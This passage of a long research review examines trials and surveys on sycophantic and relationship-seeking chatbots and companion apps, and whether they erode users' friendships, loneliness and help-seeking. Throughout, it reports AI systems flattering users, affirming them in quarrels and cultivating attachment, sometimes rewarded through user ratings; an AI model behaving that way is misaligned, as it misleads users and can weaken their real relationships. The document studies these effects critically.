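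Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were about half a point less willing, a drop of roughly 10%, and felt about one point more in the right. Yet they rated its replies about half a point higher in quality and were more inclined to use it again. A developer who trained on their quality ratings would reward the replies that left people less willing to make amends.

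In two further experiments, Cheng and colleagues asked 1,605 people to imagine themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply. Willingness to repair the relationship was 28% lower after an affirming reply in one experiment and 21% lower in the other. In the second, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its replies influenced them about as much. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an affirming one.

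These are big effects for one reply, but the comparison may make affirmation look worse than it is. The experiments had no neutral group, because people often took neutral replies as agreement. So the results can't separate affirmation making people less willing to apologise from disapproval making them more willing. The experiments also measured intentions, which people don't always act on. And some of the 800 people may have been right about their quarrel, and so had little to apologise for.

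In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,099 people discuss conflicts with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. After one conversation, the sycophantic AI had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues had asked about something slightly different, since Joan could stop blaming her sister for a quarrel and still not ring her. Still, the result suggests that the disapproving replies in the earlier experiments may account for part of the gap.

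### The next conversation with a friend

That experiment supplemented the five main studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, which had 3,075 participants in total. The sycophantic AI in these studies agreed with users and supported their reasoning, while the neutral one set out several perspectives without taking sides. Both ran on GPT-4o, which tended to agree with people anyway, so the researchers needed a second step to remove the affirming language from the neutral replies.

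In the first study, 228 people rated the kinds of support they would want with a personal problem. Some rated support from someone close to them, and others rated support from an AI. People wanted much more understanding and validation from someone close to them than from an AI, but about the same amount of practical advice from each.

In the second study, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the two AIs. They rated the sycophantic AI 0.54 standard deviations higher for care and understanding and 0.73 higher for validation, but found its information no more useful. So the sycophantic AI was better at providing the support that people said they mainly wanted from friends and family.

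In the third study, 592 people each named someone they would normally go to with their problem, discussed it with an AI, and then said how they expected a talk with that person to go. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make themselves understood, by 0.18 of a standard deviation. They also scored 0.26 higher on "conversational sufficiency", the feeling of having talked about the problem enough. Both effects were somewhat larger when the person named was a friend or relative than a romantic partner.

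An effect of 0.18 is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one from the sycophantic group would expect more effort about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. For sufficiency, the figure is about 57%.

If Joan talks through a bad shift with an AI at midnight, she may feel no need to go over it again with her sister on Saturday. Displacement could begin this way, but she might have had just as little left to tell her sister after talking to a colleague. The study compared two AIs and had no group that talked to a person, so it can't show whether an AI reduces the need to talk any more than a friend does. The expectation of effort is harder to explain this way, since talking to one understanding friend doesn't obviously make talking to the next seem like hard work. But the researchers measured only what people expected, and the real conversation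 might have gone well.

### Three weeks of agreement

The fourth study by Ibrahim and colleagues is the most relevant experiment so far, because it tracked both how people felt after conversations and how they felt about their social lives. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI that questioned their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks, choosing from 16 topics. Many of the topics involved a doubtful decision, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

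People felt better after talking with the sycophantic AI than after talking with the other two, and found it more helpful and understanding. Their sense of being understood grew over the three weeks, even though the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations. Their mood after conversations didn't improve further.

But outside the conversations, people with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with the neutral AI. The gap is equivalent to about one person in five giving a rating one point lower. The two groups spent the same amount of time with other people. Their general emotional wellbeing didn't differ either, so a mood questionnaire like Joan's would probably have missed the lower satisfaction.

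They also became more willing to take personal problems to the AI. People in every group still preferred to ask friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. The preference weakened early in the study and stayed weaker. An early drop that then levels off would not add up to a large loss over two years.

The researchers suggest that an AI that is always understanding raises the standard by which people judge their friends. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in social satisfaction. But the sycophantic AI did not significantly change how well people felt others understood them, so the gap narrowed mainly because the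 AI's score went up.

If this explanation is right, it works in the opposite direction from hedonic adaptation. Someone who gets used to seeing fewer friends may rate a shrinking social life as highly as before, while someone who gets used to a very understanding AI may rate an unchanged social life lower. Researchers who ask only about satisfaction could therefore miss a real loss in the first case and report a loss that didn't happen in the second, which is a reason to count contacts and confidants as well.

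There are good reasons to be cautious about the result on satisfaction. The researchers had registered it in advance as exploratory, not as one of the study's four main outcomes. Of those four, only the preference for advice from people changed. The other three were feeling understood by others, intellectual humility and how people saw themselves relative to the average person. The researchers also chose topics on which uncritical agreement could do harm, and agreement about what to cook or which job to apply for may have no such effect.

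The 0.19-point difference is also between people who used a sycophantic AI and people who used a neutral one, so it doesn't show that the sycophantic AI left people less satisfied than they would have been with no AI. Perhaps the neutral AI improved people's social lives a little by helping them see a friend's side of things, and the sycophantic one didn't.

The researchers tested whether the effects on the main outcomes were concentrated among people with few friends or a great deal of trust in AI, and found no sign that they were. That makes the problem harder to solve by protecting only a vulnerable minority, although such tests need even more participants than the main comparison and could have missed a moderate difference.

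In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three AIs, without being told which was which, and chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Choosing between AIs after three exchanges closely resembles the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. Still, over 45% preferred an AI that didn't automatically agree with them, so a developer who made one would still have users.

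### Four weeks with an AI that seeks a bond

Besides agreeing with users, an AI can be pleasant company by joking, talking about its feelings and showing an interest in seeing them again. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) call such a model "relationship-seeking" in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 British adults for conversations of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

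To control how relationship-seeking the model was, the researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it wrote a reply. Adding the full vector to Llama-3.1-70B made it warm and sociable, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Adding or subtracting half the vector gave milder versions. Steering worked better than written instructions, which users could override by asking the chatbot to act differently. The main comparison is between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions.

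The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British politics. Participants recorded their mood before and after the emotional conversations. Relationship-seeking AI improved mood by 2.53 percentage points more than relationship-avoiding AI did, but this effect weakened over the month.

The appeal of the relationship-seeking AI faded too. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated it 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding AI at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. About half of this change came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking AI and half from people warming to the other. At the same pace, the lead would have disappeared after another 11 sessions, or just over two weeks. People found the two about equally helpful throughout.

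This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to train on longer-term ratings. A developer who collected ratings only after the first conversation would overestimate how much people like a relationship-seeking AI. A month of ratings would correct much of that error, because people got bored with the AI in that time. In the earlier worked example, by contrast, comfort still had the higher ratings after a month, because its harm came through lost support.

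People became more attached to the AI even as they found it less engaging. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. This rating, the study's measure of separation distress, was about 6 points higher with relationship-seeking AI. It rose over the month in every group, and faster with relationship-seeking AI. People who had used relationship-seeking AI also rated themselves 5.83 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

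Kirk and colleagues compare this to the difference between liking and wanting in addiction research, in which people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. They classified 23% of participants as following this pattern. They estimated that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking AI rather than a relationship-avoiding one, one more person followed it. When the conversations were also emotional, there was one more for every 11 people.

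"Dependency" may be too strong a word for what they measured. Much of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose access. It is fairly normal to be a little sad when a month of daily conversations ends, as with a holiday or a television series. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, but averaged over all the versions, those with relationship-seeking AI were not significantly more likely to do so. Many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, though 15.8% of them felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the other versions.

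People liked the moderately relationship-seeking version best and became most attached to it, while the version with the full vector put some of them off. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale, the typical 2025 model was a little over halfway to the most attractive version. So a developer who only wanted to keep people coming back would do better with a friendly assistant, slightly warmer than those on sale in 2025, than with an extremely clingy one.

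Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt more understood as the weeks went by, while Kirk and colleagues found that they felt less understood, whichever version they used. The two trials used different models and questions and took place in different countries. The results may differ because Kirk and colleagues used an older, weaker model, which may have started to repeat itself over 20 sessions, but they didn't test this.

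### Did anyone end the month lonelier?

At the start and end of the four weeks, Kirk and colleagues gave participants the WHO-5 wellbeing index, eight items from the UCLA Loneliness Scale, the six-item Lubben scale and a short questionnaire on depression and anxiety. Because many of the answers were correlated, the researchers combined them into two scores, for emotional health and social health. The social health score covers loneliness and social ties, so it comes fairly close to measuring available support, although the Lubben items are too coarse to register the loss of one or two friends among many.

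Relationship-seeking AI made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. The estimated difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). For social health, it was 0.04 standard deviations in favour of relationship-seeking AI (−0.02 to 0.10).

The interval for social health suggests that any harm from relationship-seeking AI during the month was probably no more than 0.02 of a standard deviation, which is too small for anyone to notice. But the trial can't rule out a loss of that size every month, which would add up to 0.48 of a standard deviation over two years. The same multiplication turns the central estimate into a gain of almost one standard deviation, and the top of the interval into an implausible gain of 2.4. Taken at face value, the data slightly favour a benefit, but they are very weak evidence about effects over two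 years.

Both groups talked to an AI every weekday. If talking to any AI made people spend less time with friends or confide in them less, this would have happened about equally in both groups, and comparing them would not reveal it. The trial is therefore evidence about how an AI should behave, but not about whether people should confide in one.

The topic of conversation did make a small difference. People who discussed their emotions for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. This surprised the researchers because the emotional conversations had been more appealing at first. Compared with 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once, the emotional group was no worse off and the political group was slightly better off. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations took the place of something more beneficial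 rather than causing harm. The comparison with one-time users is weaker than the others because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the one-off or month-long study.

The 21-day trial mentioned earlier, Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), did have a group without a chatbot. Participants spent at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or on an 18-item measure of social health, which covers things like belonging to a community. However, a trial this small can rule out only a large effect.

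One of their results goes against the idea that comfort from a chatbot reduces the urge to find company. In the weekly surveys, participants rated how much they wanted someone to talk to, support and company "right now". After one week the Replika group scored 1.95 out of 5 and the word-game group 1.46. The gap was about the same after two weeks, but it had gone by day 21. Perhaps chatting to Replika reminded people of what they were missing, but the questions didn't specify human company, so some of them may have wanted more Replika.

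The trial also shows that people's own judgments can be unreliable. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to report that it had improved their relationships with family and friends (correlation 0.71 on day 21), yet they scored no better on the social health measure. After the first week, the same pattern appeared in a weaker form among people playing word games, which probably did little for their family relationships. Some people may give generous answers about anything they enjoy. If so, a developer who asked Joan whether the assistant had been good for her friendships would learn more about how much she liked it than about its effect on her friendships.

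### Time spent with a chatbot

None of these trials let people use an AI as much as they liked and then looked at who used it most. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer. The researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they chose.

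After four weeks, people were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. We would expect this if a chatbot eased loneliness and so reduced the urge to see people. But every participant used ChatGPT, so a holiday or a change in the weather could also have caused both changes, as the researchers point out.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it, after accounting for their starting levels. But nobody was randomly assigned to heavier use, so people whose social lives were getting worse for other reasons may have talked to the chatbot more as a result. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged less than 28, which isn't very heavy use by ordinary standards.

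In the randomised comparisons, warmer designs did not consistently do more harm. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people given the expressive voice were slightly less lonely than those who typed, and less emotionally dependent on it. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent. These advantages tended to disappear among people who used the chatbot longer each day.

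Fang and colleagues also classified the chatbot's messages. The typed replies mentioned the value of human connection and suggested social activities more often than the spoken ones did, but the people who received them did slightly worse than the people using voice. Typed and spoken conversations differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that such suggestions are useless. But it is a reason not to assume, as the earlier worked example did, that an assistant that mentions a user's friends will preserve those friendships, since Joan could read a kind reminder about her sister every night and never act on it.

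### Relief from loneliness

The favourable evidence deserves as much weight. De Freitas and colleagues found that AI companions reduce loneliness, and Fang and colleagues cite several studies that found similar short-term benefits. A few hours of relief is worth having for someone awake at two in the morning with no friend to call, and it is still a benefit even though a year-long study might find something else.

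In the two-week trial with new university students described earlier (Li et al., 2026), the chatbot improved mood, but only texting a fellow student reduced loneliness. Li and colleagues chose the fellow students at random, so the human partners didn't have the advantage of being old friends.

This is consistent with the findings of De Freitas and colleagues, because a conversation can ease loneliness for an evening without changing how lonely someone feels two weeks later. The students had also just arrived at university, surrounded by people in the same position, and the person they texted could become a friend. A housebound man of 80 might have no such person to text, and the chatbot's effect on his mood might be the best help available. The trial is more relevant to Joan, who has a sister and two college friends she could write to.

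Luettgau and colleagues (2025) state their main finding in their title, *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. Depending on the advice, following it could help or harm someone's relationships, and a wellbeing rating can miss either effect. If Joan's assistant told her to ring her sister and she did, her score might not move, even though she had kept up a relationship she may need later. Her score might also stay the same if she followed advice to stop bothering with her sister.

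### Where mood and relationships come apart

In some of these trials, how people felt in the moment and their relationships with others changed in different directions, or only one changed. In others, both changed in the same direction or no difference appeared. The table also includes the earlier trial in which Zhao and colleagues paid people to stop using AI assistants for two weeks.

| Trial | Feeling in the moment | Relationships | Comparison | Split? |
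|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, one conversation | Sycophantic replies rated higher | Less willing to repair a quarrel | Disapproving AI | Yes, in intentions |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Better after sycophantic conversations | Less satisfied, but no less time with people | Neutral AI | Yes, in satisfaction |
| Li and colleagues, two weeks | Less negative after a chatbot than after journaling | Loneliness fell only after texting a student | Journaling or a student | Yes, a missed benefit |
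| Zhao and colleagues, two weeks | No significant change without AI | Less lonely, more contact without AI | One day without AI | Yes |
| Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | Better, but fading | No clear difference | Relationship-avoiding AI | Only a short-lived lift |
| Guingrich and Graziano, three weeks | Wanted company more for two weeks | No clear difference | Word games | No |
| Fang and colleagues, heavier users over four weeks | Lonelier | Socialised less | Lighter users, not randomised | No |

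The heavier users in the last row are an important exception to the worry that ratings miss the erosion of relationships. They felt worse and saw fewer people, so a developer who regularly asked about loneliness would have noticed something wrong. If this is usual among people who rely heavily on an AI, ordinary ratings may be a better safeguard than they seem, at least if the questions cover more than mood.

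These four studies differ in what they imply about erosion. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do about a single quarrel. In the trial by Li and colleagues, the students with a chatbot missed a chance to feel less lonely but lost nothing else. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people were less satisfied with their social lives but spent as many hours on them as before. Only Zhao and colleagues found a difference in how much people saw each other. They took AI away from existing users, and the effect of that may not be the reverse of the effect of giving it to new ones.

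There is little evidence that an AI's design affects how much people see their friends and family. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the sycophantic AI made no significant difference. Fang and colleagues found that, among people who used the chatbot longer each day, those with the neutral voice socialised less than those who typed, but the study did not randomly assign how long people used it. Design may have little effect on whether AI use displaces time with other people, or three or four weeks may be too soon for much displacement to show. The participants were also mostly paid volunteers following a schedule, and ten minutes a day leaves plenty of time to call family. Joan, by contrast, began talking to her assistant because she was upset, at a time when she would otherwise have wanted someone to call.

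## What have studies lasting a year found?

No randomised trial of AI companionship appears to have lasted a year. The year-long studies survey people who choose whether to talk to a chatbot, how often and about what. These people are more like Joan than the volunteers who chatted for ten scheduled minutes a day were, but cause and effect are much harder to separate. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviewed 51 peer-reviewed works on how people rely on conversational AI or become attached to it. Of these, 22 reported evidence on how such use relates to loneliness, mood and similar outcomes, mostly from surveys at a single point in time. Yan rated six of the 22 as moderately strong evidence about which way an effect runs, and none as strong.

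### Which came first, the loneliness or the chatbot?

If a survey finds that people who confide in chatbots are lonelier than others, the chatbots may have made them lonely, or they may have turned to chatbots for company because they were already lonely (reverse causation). Asking the same people several times helps separate these explanations by showing whether their loneliness or their chatbot use changed first.

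Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) describes the study in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. The participants were 40 years old on average, and half lived in the United Kingdom. Each of the four surveys asked how often, in the previous four months, participants had turned to chatbots socially, for instance for company or for help with a big decision, and how emotionally isolated from other people they had felt. At any one time, between 26% and 30% had used a chatbot socially.

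A simple version of the analysis uses two equations:

isolation next time = a × isolation now + b × chatbot use now

chatbot use next time = c × chatbot use now + d × isolation now

The terms with a and c account for how people tend to stay much as they were. If lonely people turn to chatbots, d is above zero, and if chatbots make people lonelier, b is above zero. Folk and Dunn found evidence for both. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use later felt more isolated.

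This apparent vicious circle could be very weak. Suppose, for illustration, that b and d are both 0.1, with everything measured in standard deviations. If Joan were one standard deviation more isolated in January, she would use her assistant 0.1 more in May, which would make her 0.01 more isolated in September. Among the real participants, average social use didn't change significantly over the year, so there was no sign of a spiral in the group as a whole.

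Even if chatbot use comes before isolation, it may not be the cause. Suppose Joan's sister takes a job with evening shifts in March. Joan talks to the assistant more that spring, and by summer she feels cut off because the missed calls have added up. In the data, the chatbot use would come before the isolation, although the sister's job caused both. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as a breakup, a move or a new baby, and found that none was associated with a later increase in chatbot use, but such a list wouldn't include a sister's new shifts.

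The study also lost people along the way. Of the 2,149 who answered at least one survey, 979 answered all four.

### The shorter measure was the one that moved

Folk and Dunn also used a broader measure of social connection, which tends to be more stable. On this measure, people who felt less connected used chatbots more four months later, but increased use did not significantly predict lower connection afterwards.

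The number of questions can't be what matters most, because these results are the reverse of what we would expect if brief measures missed harm and fuller ones revealed it. The isolation measure was a single question, but it covered the previous four months, and Folk and Dunn repeated it for a year. Unlike the WHO-5, it also asked about other people.

The reason the broader measure didn't change is less clear. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn suggests that chatbot use affects how isolated people feel more readily than their overall view of themselves. If so, connection might still decline in a longer study. There is also little change for chatbot use to predict when hardly anyone's score changes much in four months.

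Another possibility is that people's friendships were fine and only their feelings about them got worse. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, satisfaction with social life differed between the groups but time with others didn't. Asking participants to name the people they could call in a crisis would help distinguish these explanations.

The two effects may not differ in size. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that chatbot use raised isolation by 0.05 standard deviations and lowered connection by 0.03, each with a standard error of 0.02. Only the first effect would be statistically significant, but the difference in size could easily be due to chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

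A developer could easily add a question about isolation to Joan's Sunday form, and these results are a reason to do so, but it might not improve the reward much. Folk and Dunn's surveys were four months apart, so they can't tell whether isolation rose within a week of heavier use or only after several months. If it took months, a one-week attribution window would miss it.

### A year on Character.AI

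About three in ten of Folk and Dunn's participants used chatbots socially at all. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied much more involved users. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors and other invented personas. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey.

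The researchers measured intensity of chatbot use, companionship use, and self-disclosure, which means sharing personal thoughts and experiences. Intensity combined how much time people spent with chatbots and how much chatbots were part of their daily lives. One of its questions closely resembles an item on the Lubben scale, except that it asks how many chatbots the person feels at ease discussing private matters with. Wellbeing was the average of six answers, three about life satisfaction and mood and three about loneliness, belonging and support.

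Use tended to become more personal. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots at the second survey, 173 had described the relationship in terms of companionship at the start, and 217 did so a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and disclosed more to them, even if companionship hadn't been their main purpose. Joan, who started talking to her assistant about bad shifts, would fit this pattern.

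The link to wellbeing was weaker than the paper's subtitle, *Sustained AI Companionship Predicts Lower Well-Being Through Lower Human Interaction*, might suggest. Zhang and colleagues report it in standardised coefficients (β). A β of −0.17 means that people one standard deviation higher on the first measure averaged 0.17 standard deviations lower on the second, with the other factors in the model held constant.

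| Chatbot use at the second survey | Link to time with people in person | Link to wellbeing through that time | Remaining link to wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The third column comes from multiplying the strengths of two links. More intensive users spent less time with people (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others reported higher wellbeing (0.14). The product is about −0.02, or a fiftieth of a standard deviation, which is too small for anyone to notice in their own life.

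Zhang and colleagues' coefficients don't support their conclusion that lower in-person contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing. The remaining links in the last column are more than twice as large as the part that runs through in-person time, though they are not statistically significant. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots, the remaining link for intensity was −0.11 and statistically significant. So if chatbot use does lower wellbeing, most of the effect probably comes through something other than reduced in-person contact.

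Earlier use had no detectable direct link to later wellbeing. For intensity of use, β was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06). If two people started with the same wellbeing and used chatbots equally at the end, the one who had used them more a year before was not detectably worse off. If chatbot use slowly eroded support, past use should be linked to later wellbeing, so this result is weak evidence against such erosion. But the interval includes a modest effect, and a better mood could offset a loss of support in the six-item average.

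### Everything on the same day

The study lasted a year, but its evidence on displacement comes from a single survey. Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only at the end, in the same questionnaire as the final questions on chatbot use and wellbeing. They know that heavier users saw less of other people than lighter users did, but not whether the heavier users had seen more of people a year earlier. A man who has avoided company for ten years and recently started using Character.AI would contribute to the −0.17 without having lost any time with friends.

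The model adjusts for how people felt at the start when it predicts their later wellbeing, but not when it predicts how much time they spent with others. Someone who was already miserable may have both stayed at home and talked to chatbots. Folk and Dunn's finding that isolation tends to precede chatbot use supports this possibility.

The question about time was crude as well. It asked how much time per day people had spent face to face with others in the past week, including classmates and coworkers, and the highest option was "more than 3 hours". Joan, who works in a hospital pharmacy, would tick that option in January and again in June, regardless of how much time she spent with her sister.

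Zhang and colleagues tested some of these weaknesses. Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had given up chatbots, and the main analysis counted their use as zero. A user who stopped because she had found a boyfriend would then have no chatbot use, plenty of company and a good mood, and enough people like her could create the whole pattern. But when the researchers left out all 108, the links to in-person time remained, at −0.11 to −0.16.

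They also simulated use at points between the two surveys by blending each person's first and last answers. The link between use and wellbeing was negative in every blend, but it weakened as the first survey was given more weight. We would expect this if current chatbot use is correlated with current mood, whichever causes the other.

### The people who came back

Nearly 63% of the 1,182 original users never answered the second survey. Most of them had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them. About 704 were no longer active there, and of the about 478 the researchers could still reach, 439 (92%) answered.

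That isn't reassuring, because people didn't leave the website at random. Holding other factors constant, each extra standard deviation of wellbeing at the start lowered the odds of returning by about 27%, and each extra standard deviation of intensity of use lowered them by about 37%. The second survey therefore had a larger share of unhappy people than the first and a smaller share of the heaviest users. Because dropout was related to both chatbot use and wellbeing, it may have distorted the link between them, as in the simulations by Gustavson and colleagues.

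The researchers used a standard correction that estimates each person's chance of returning and includes that estimate in the model. They acknowledge that the correction can't remove bias from factors they didn't measure.

Dropout also makes the raw averages misleading. The average rating for a sense of belonging was 4.50 out of 7 in the first survey and 3.82 in the second, and the averages for life satisfaction were 4.99 and 4.41. The first figures cover all 1,182 people, while the second cover only the 439 who returned, who had tended to be less happy from the beginning. The lower averages are therefore not good evidence that Character.AI users' wellbeing declined over the year.

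Even a real decline in contact could have causes other than chatbots. The Association for Psychological Science describes Valeria Pfeifer's analysis of 22 studies in which more than 2,000 people carried recorders that sampled their speech. Between 2005 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, the number of words people spoke per day fell by about 338 each year, a total drop of 28%. Researchers who followed only chatbot users for several years could easily mistake such a trend for an effect of AI.

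One way to deal with such trends is to compare users with similar people who don't use the technology. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) does this with Reddit posts, which also avoids having to persuade people to complete a second questionnaire. The researchers matched users of companion chatbots such as Replika with similar non-users, measured how each group's posts changed, and subtracted one change from the other. The study covered two years, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*.

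The results were mixed. Users of companion chatbots expressed more emotion and grief and wrote more about relationships with others, but they also used more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. We wouldn't expect people who are withdrawing from others to write more about them, though a person can write a lot about friends they miss. The matching could only account for what showed in people's posts. If someone grew lonely without mentioning it, tried Replika for that reason and wrote about the loneliness later, the chatbot would appear to be the cause.

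### A harm that faded

Some of the best evidence on what a longer follow-up can change comes from research on internet use. In 1995 and 1996, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, including Robert Kraut, later a co-author of the Character.AI study, gave families in Pittsburgh a computer and an internet connection. *Internet Paradox* (Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, 1998) followed 169 people in 73 households through their first one to two years online. Heavier internet users came to talk less with their families, and their social circles shrank. They also became lonelier and reported more stress and more symptoms of depression. The researchers called this a paradox because people had mostly used the internet to communicate.

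The researchers surveyed the families again in February 1998, two to three years after the families first went online. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) reports the results for 208 people. Over the longer period, heavier use was no longer associated with smaller social circles or less talk at home. It was associated with more loneliness in the first 12 to 18 months, but not after that. The link with symptoms of depression reversed, with heavier users improving more in the later period. Of the six harms in the first report, only the increase in stress remained.

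A study that stopped after 18 months would have made the internet seem like a threat to family life. Longer studies of AI may likewise find that it isn't a threat, and anyone who wants such studies has to accept that possibility. The early harm on Character.AI, if it is harm, could be gone in three years.

Kiesler and colleagues offer two main explanations for the change. Between 1995 and 1998, the number of Americans with internet access at home more than quadrupled, which probably meant that many more of the families' friends and relatives were online. Online services had also improved and were easier to fit into daily life. The follow-up can't separate changes in the internet from changes in the people using it. Nobody randomly assigned heavier use, so both the harm and the recovery are only associations.

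The first explanation doesn't carry over well to AI. A woman who went online in 1995 could write to her sister once her sister had email too. If Joan's sister gets an AI assistant, they may each talk to an assistant rather than to each other. The second explanation could apply, since people may learn when an assistant is useful and when to ring someone instead.

One piece of evidence goes against that more hopeful possibility. In the two-week trial in which Zhao and colleagues paid people to stop using AI, loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts. How much time people spent with AI each day made no difference. If experienced users had learned to fit AI around their friendships, we might expect them to gain the least from a break. But people who signed up early may differ from later users in many other ways, so this is a hint at most.

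### The people who gained

In a second study, Kiesler and colleagues followed 446 people in the Pittsburgh area who had recently bought a computer or a television. About 83% completed the last survey a year later, more than twice the share in the Character.AI study. Heavier internet users gained larger social circles, locally (β = 0.12) and further away (0.15), and saw slightly more of friends and family face to face (0.09). They were also more stressed, knew less about local affairs and were less keen to stay in Pittsburgh.

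These averages hid a difference between extraverts and introverts. Heavier internet use went with less loneliness and higher self-esteem among extraverts, but with more loneliness and lower self-esteem among introverts. *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002) calls this a "rich get richer" pattern, since people who already had more support also tended to do better. The researchers had also considered that people with few friends might gain the most, because the internet gave them company they couldn't find nearby.

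People make the same argument for chatbots, and this time it may be right, because talking to a chatbot takes less social skill than joining a chat room full of strangers. Dunn says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people, and calls the question urgent. A long study that reported only the average effect on users could miss a harm or benefit to this group.

Kiesler and colleagues had hoped to run an experiment, offering free internet service to half of the households that had bought a computer and $225 to the other half. Within six months, 94% of the first group were online, but 84% of the second group had paid for internet service themselves. Because the gap was only ten percentage points, comparing the groups would show about a tenth of any effect the internet had, and detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about 100 times as many people. The researchers dropped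 the comparison and analysed everyone together. A year-long trial that asked half its volunteers to wait for an AI assistant would probably have the same problem, since anyone with a phone can start using one for free.

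## Do people who are comforted by AI stop asking others for help?

The year-long surveys measured how isolated people felt and how much time they spent with others, but not whether they had turned to anyone with a problem. A person could have lunch with colleagues every day and never mention that she dreads going to work. An assistant that offers comfort seems more likely to replace confiding in people than spending time with them.

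### From noticing a problem to going back

To get help, people have to notice a problem, decide they need help with it, choose whom to ask, and ask. If one conversation isn't enough, they also have to go back. Quick relief could interrupt any of these steps.

Suppose Joan has slept badly since the spring. To notice a problem, she has to see that tonight is like the last twenty nights. If the assistant calms her every time, she may think of each night as a separate upset that passed. Relief from loneliness can similarly remove a reason to ring her sister. Even if she notices the problem, she may decide she is coping, and she may be right, since many bad patches end without help.

 

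Joan may never consciously choose whom to tell when she is upset. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that emotional support from AI often grows out of ordinary tasks. She might ask an AI for help with an email to her manager about the rota, mention that she cried in the stockroom, and get a sympathetic reply before she has thought of telling anyone else.

People can ask an assistant for help without worrying that they are burdening someone. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults who had sought emotional support from AI and had recently had mental health problems. Most were already in clinical care, and their most common reason for turning to AI was that they didn't want to burden others. Someone who feels like a burden may be wrong, but they are unlikely to find out unless they ask. An assistant could also make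 it easier to ask another person by helping them work out what to say.

The last step, going back to the same person, may be the easiest to skip. If Joan told her sister in April about her bad nights and has since discussed them with the assistant twenty times, she may tell her sister in June that everything is fine.

Small effects at each step could add up to a large one, because the chances multiply. With invented numbers, if Joan had a 90% chance of getting through each of the five steps, she would complete them all about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). An assistant that lowered each chance to 85% would reduce that to 44%, and one that raised each to 95% would increase it to 77%.

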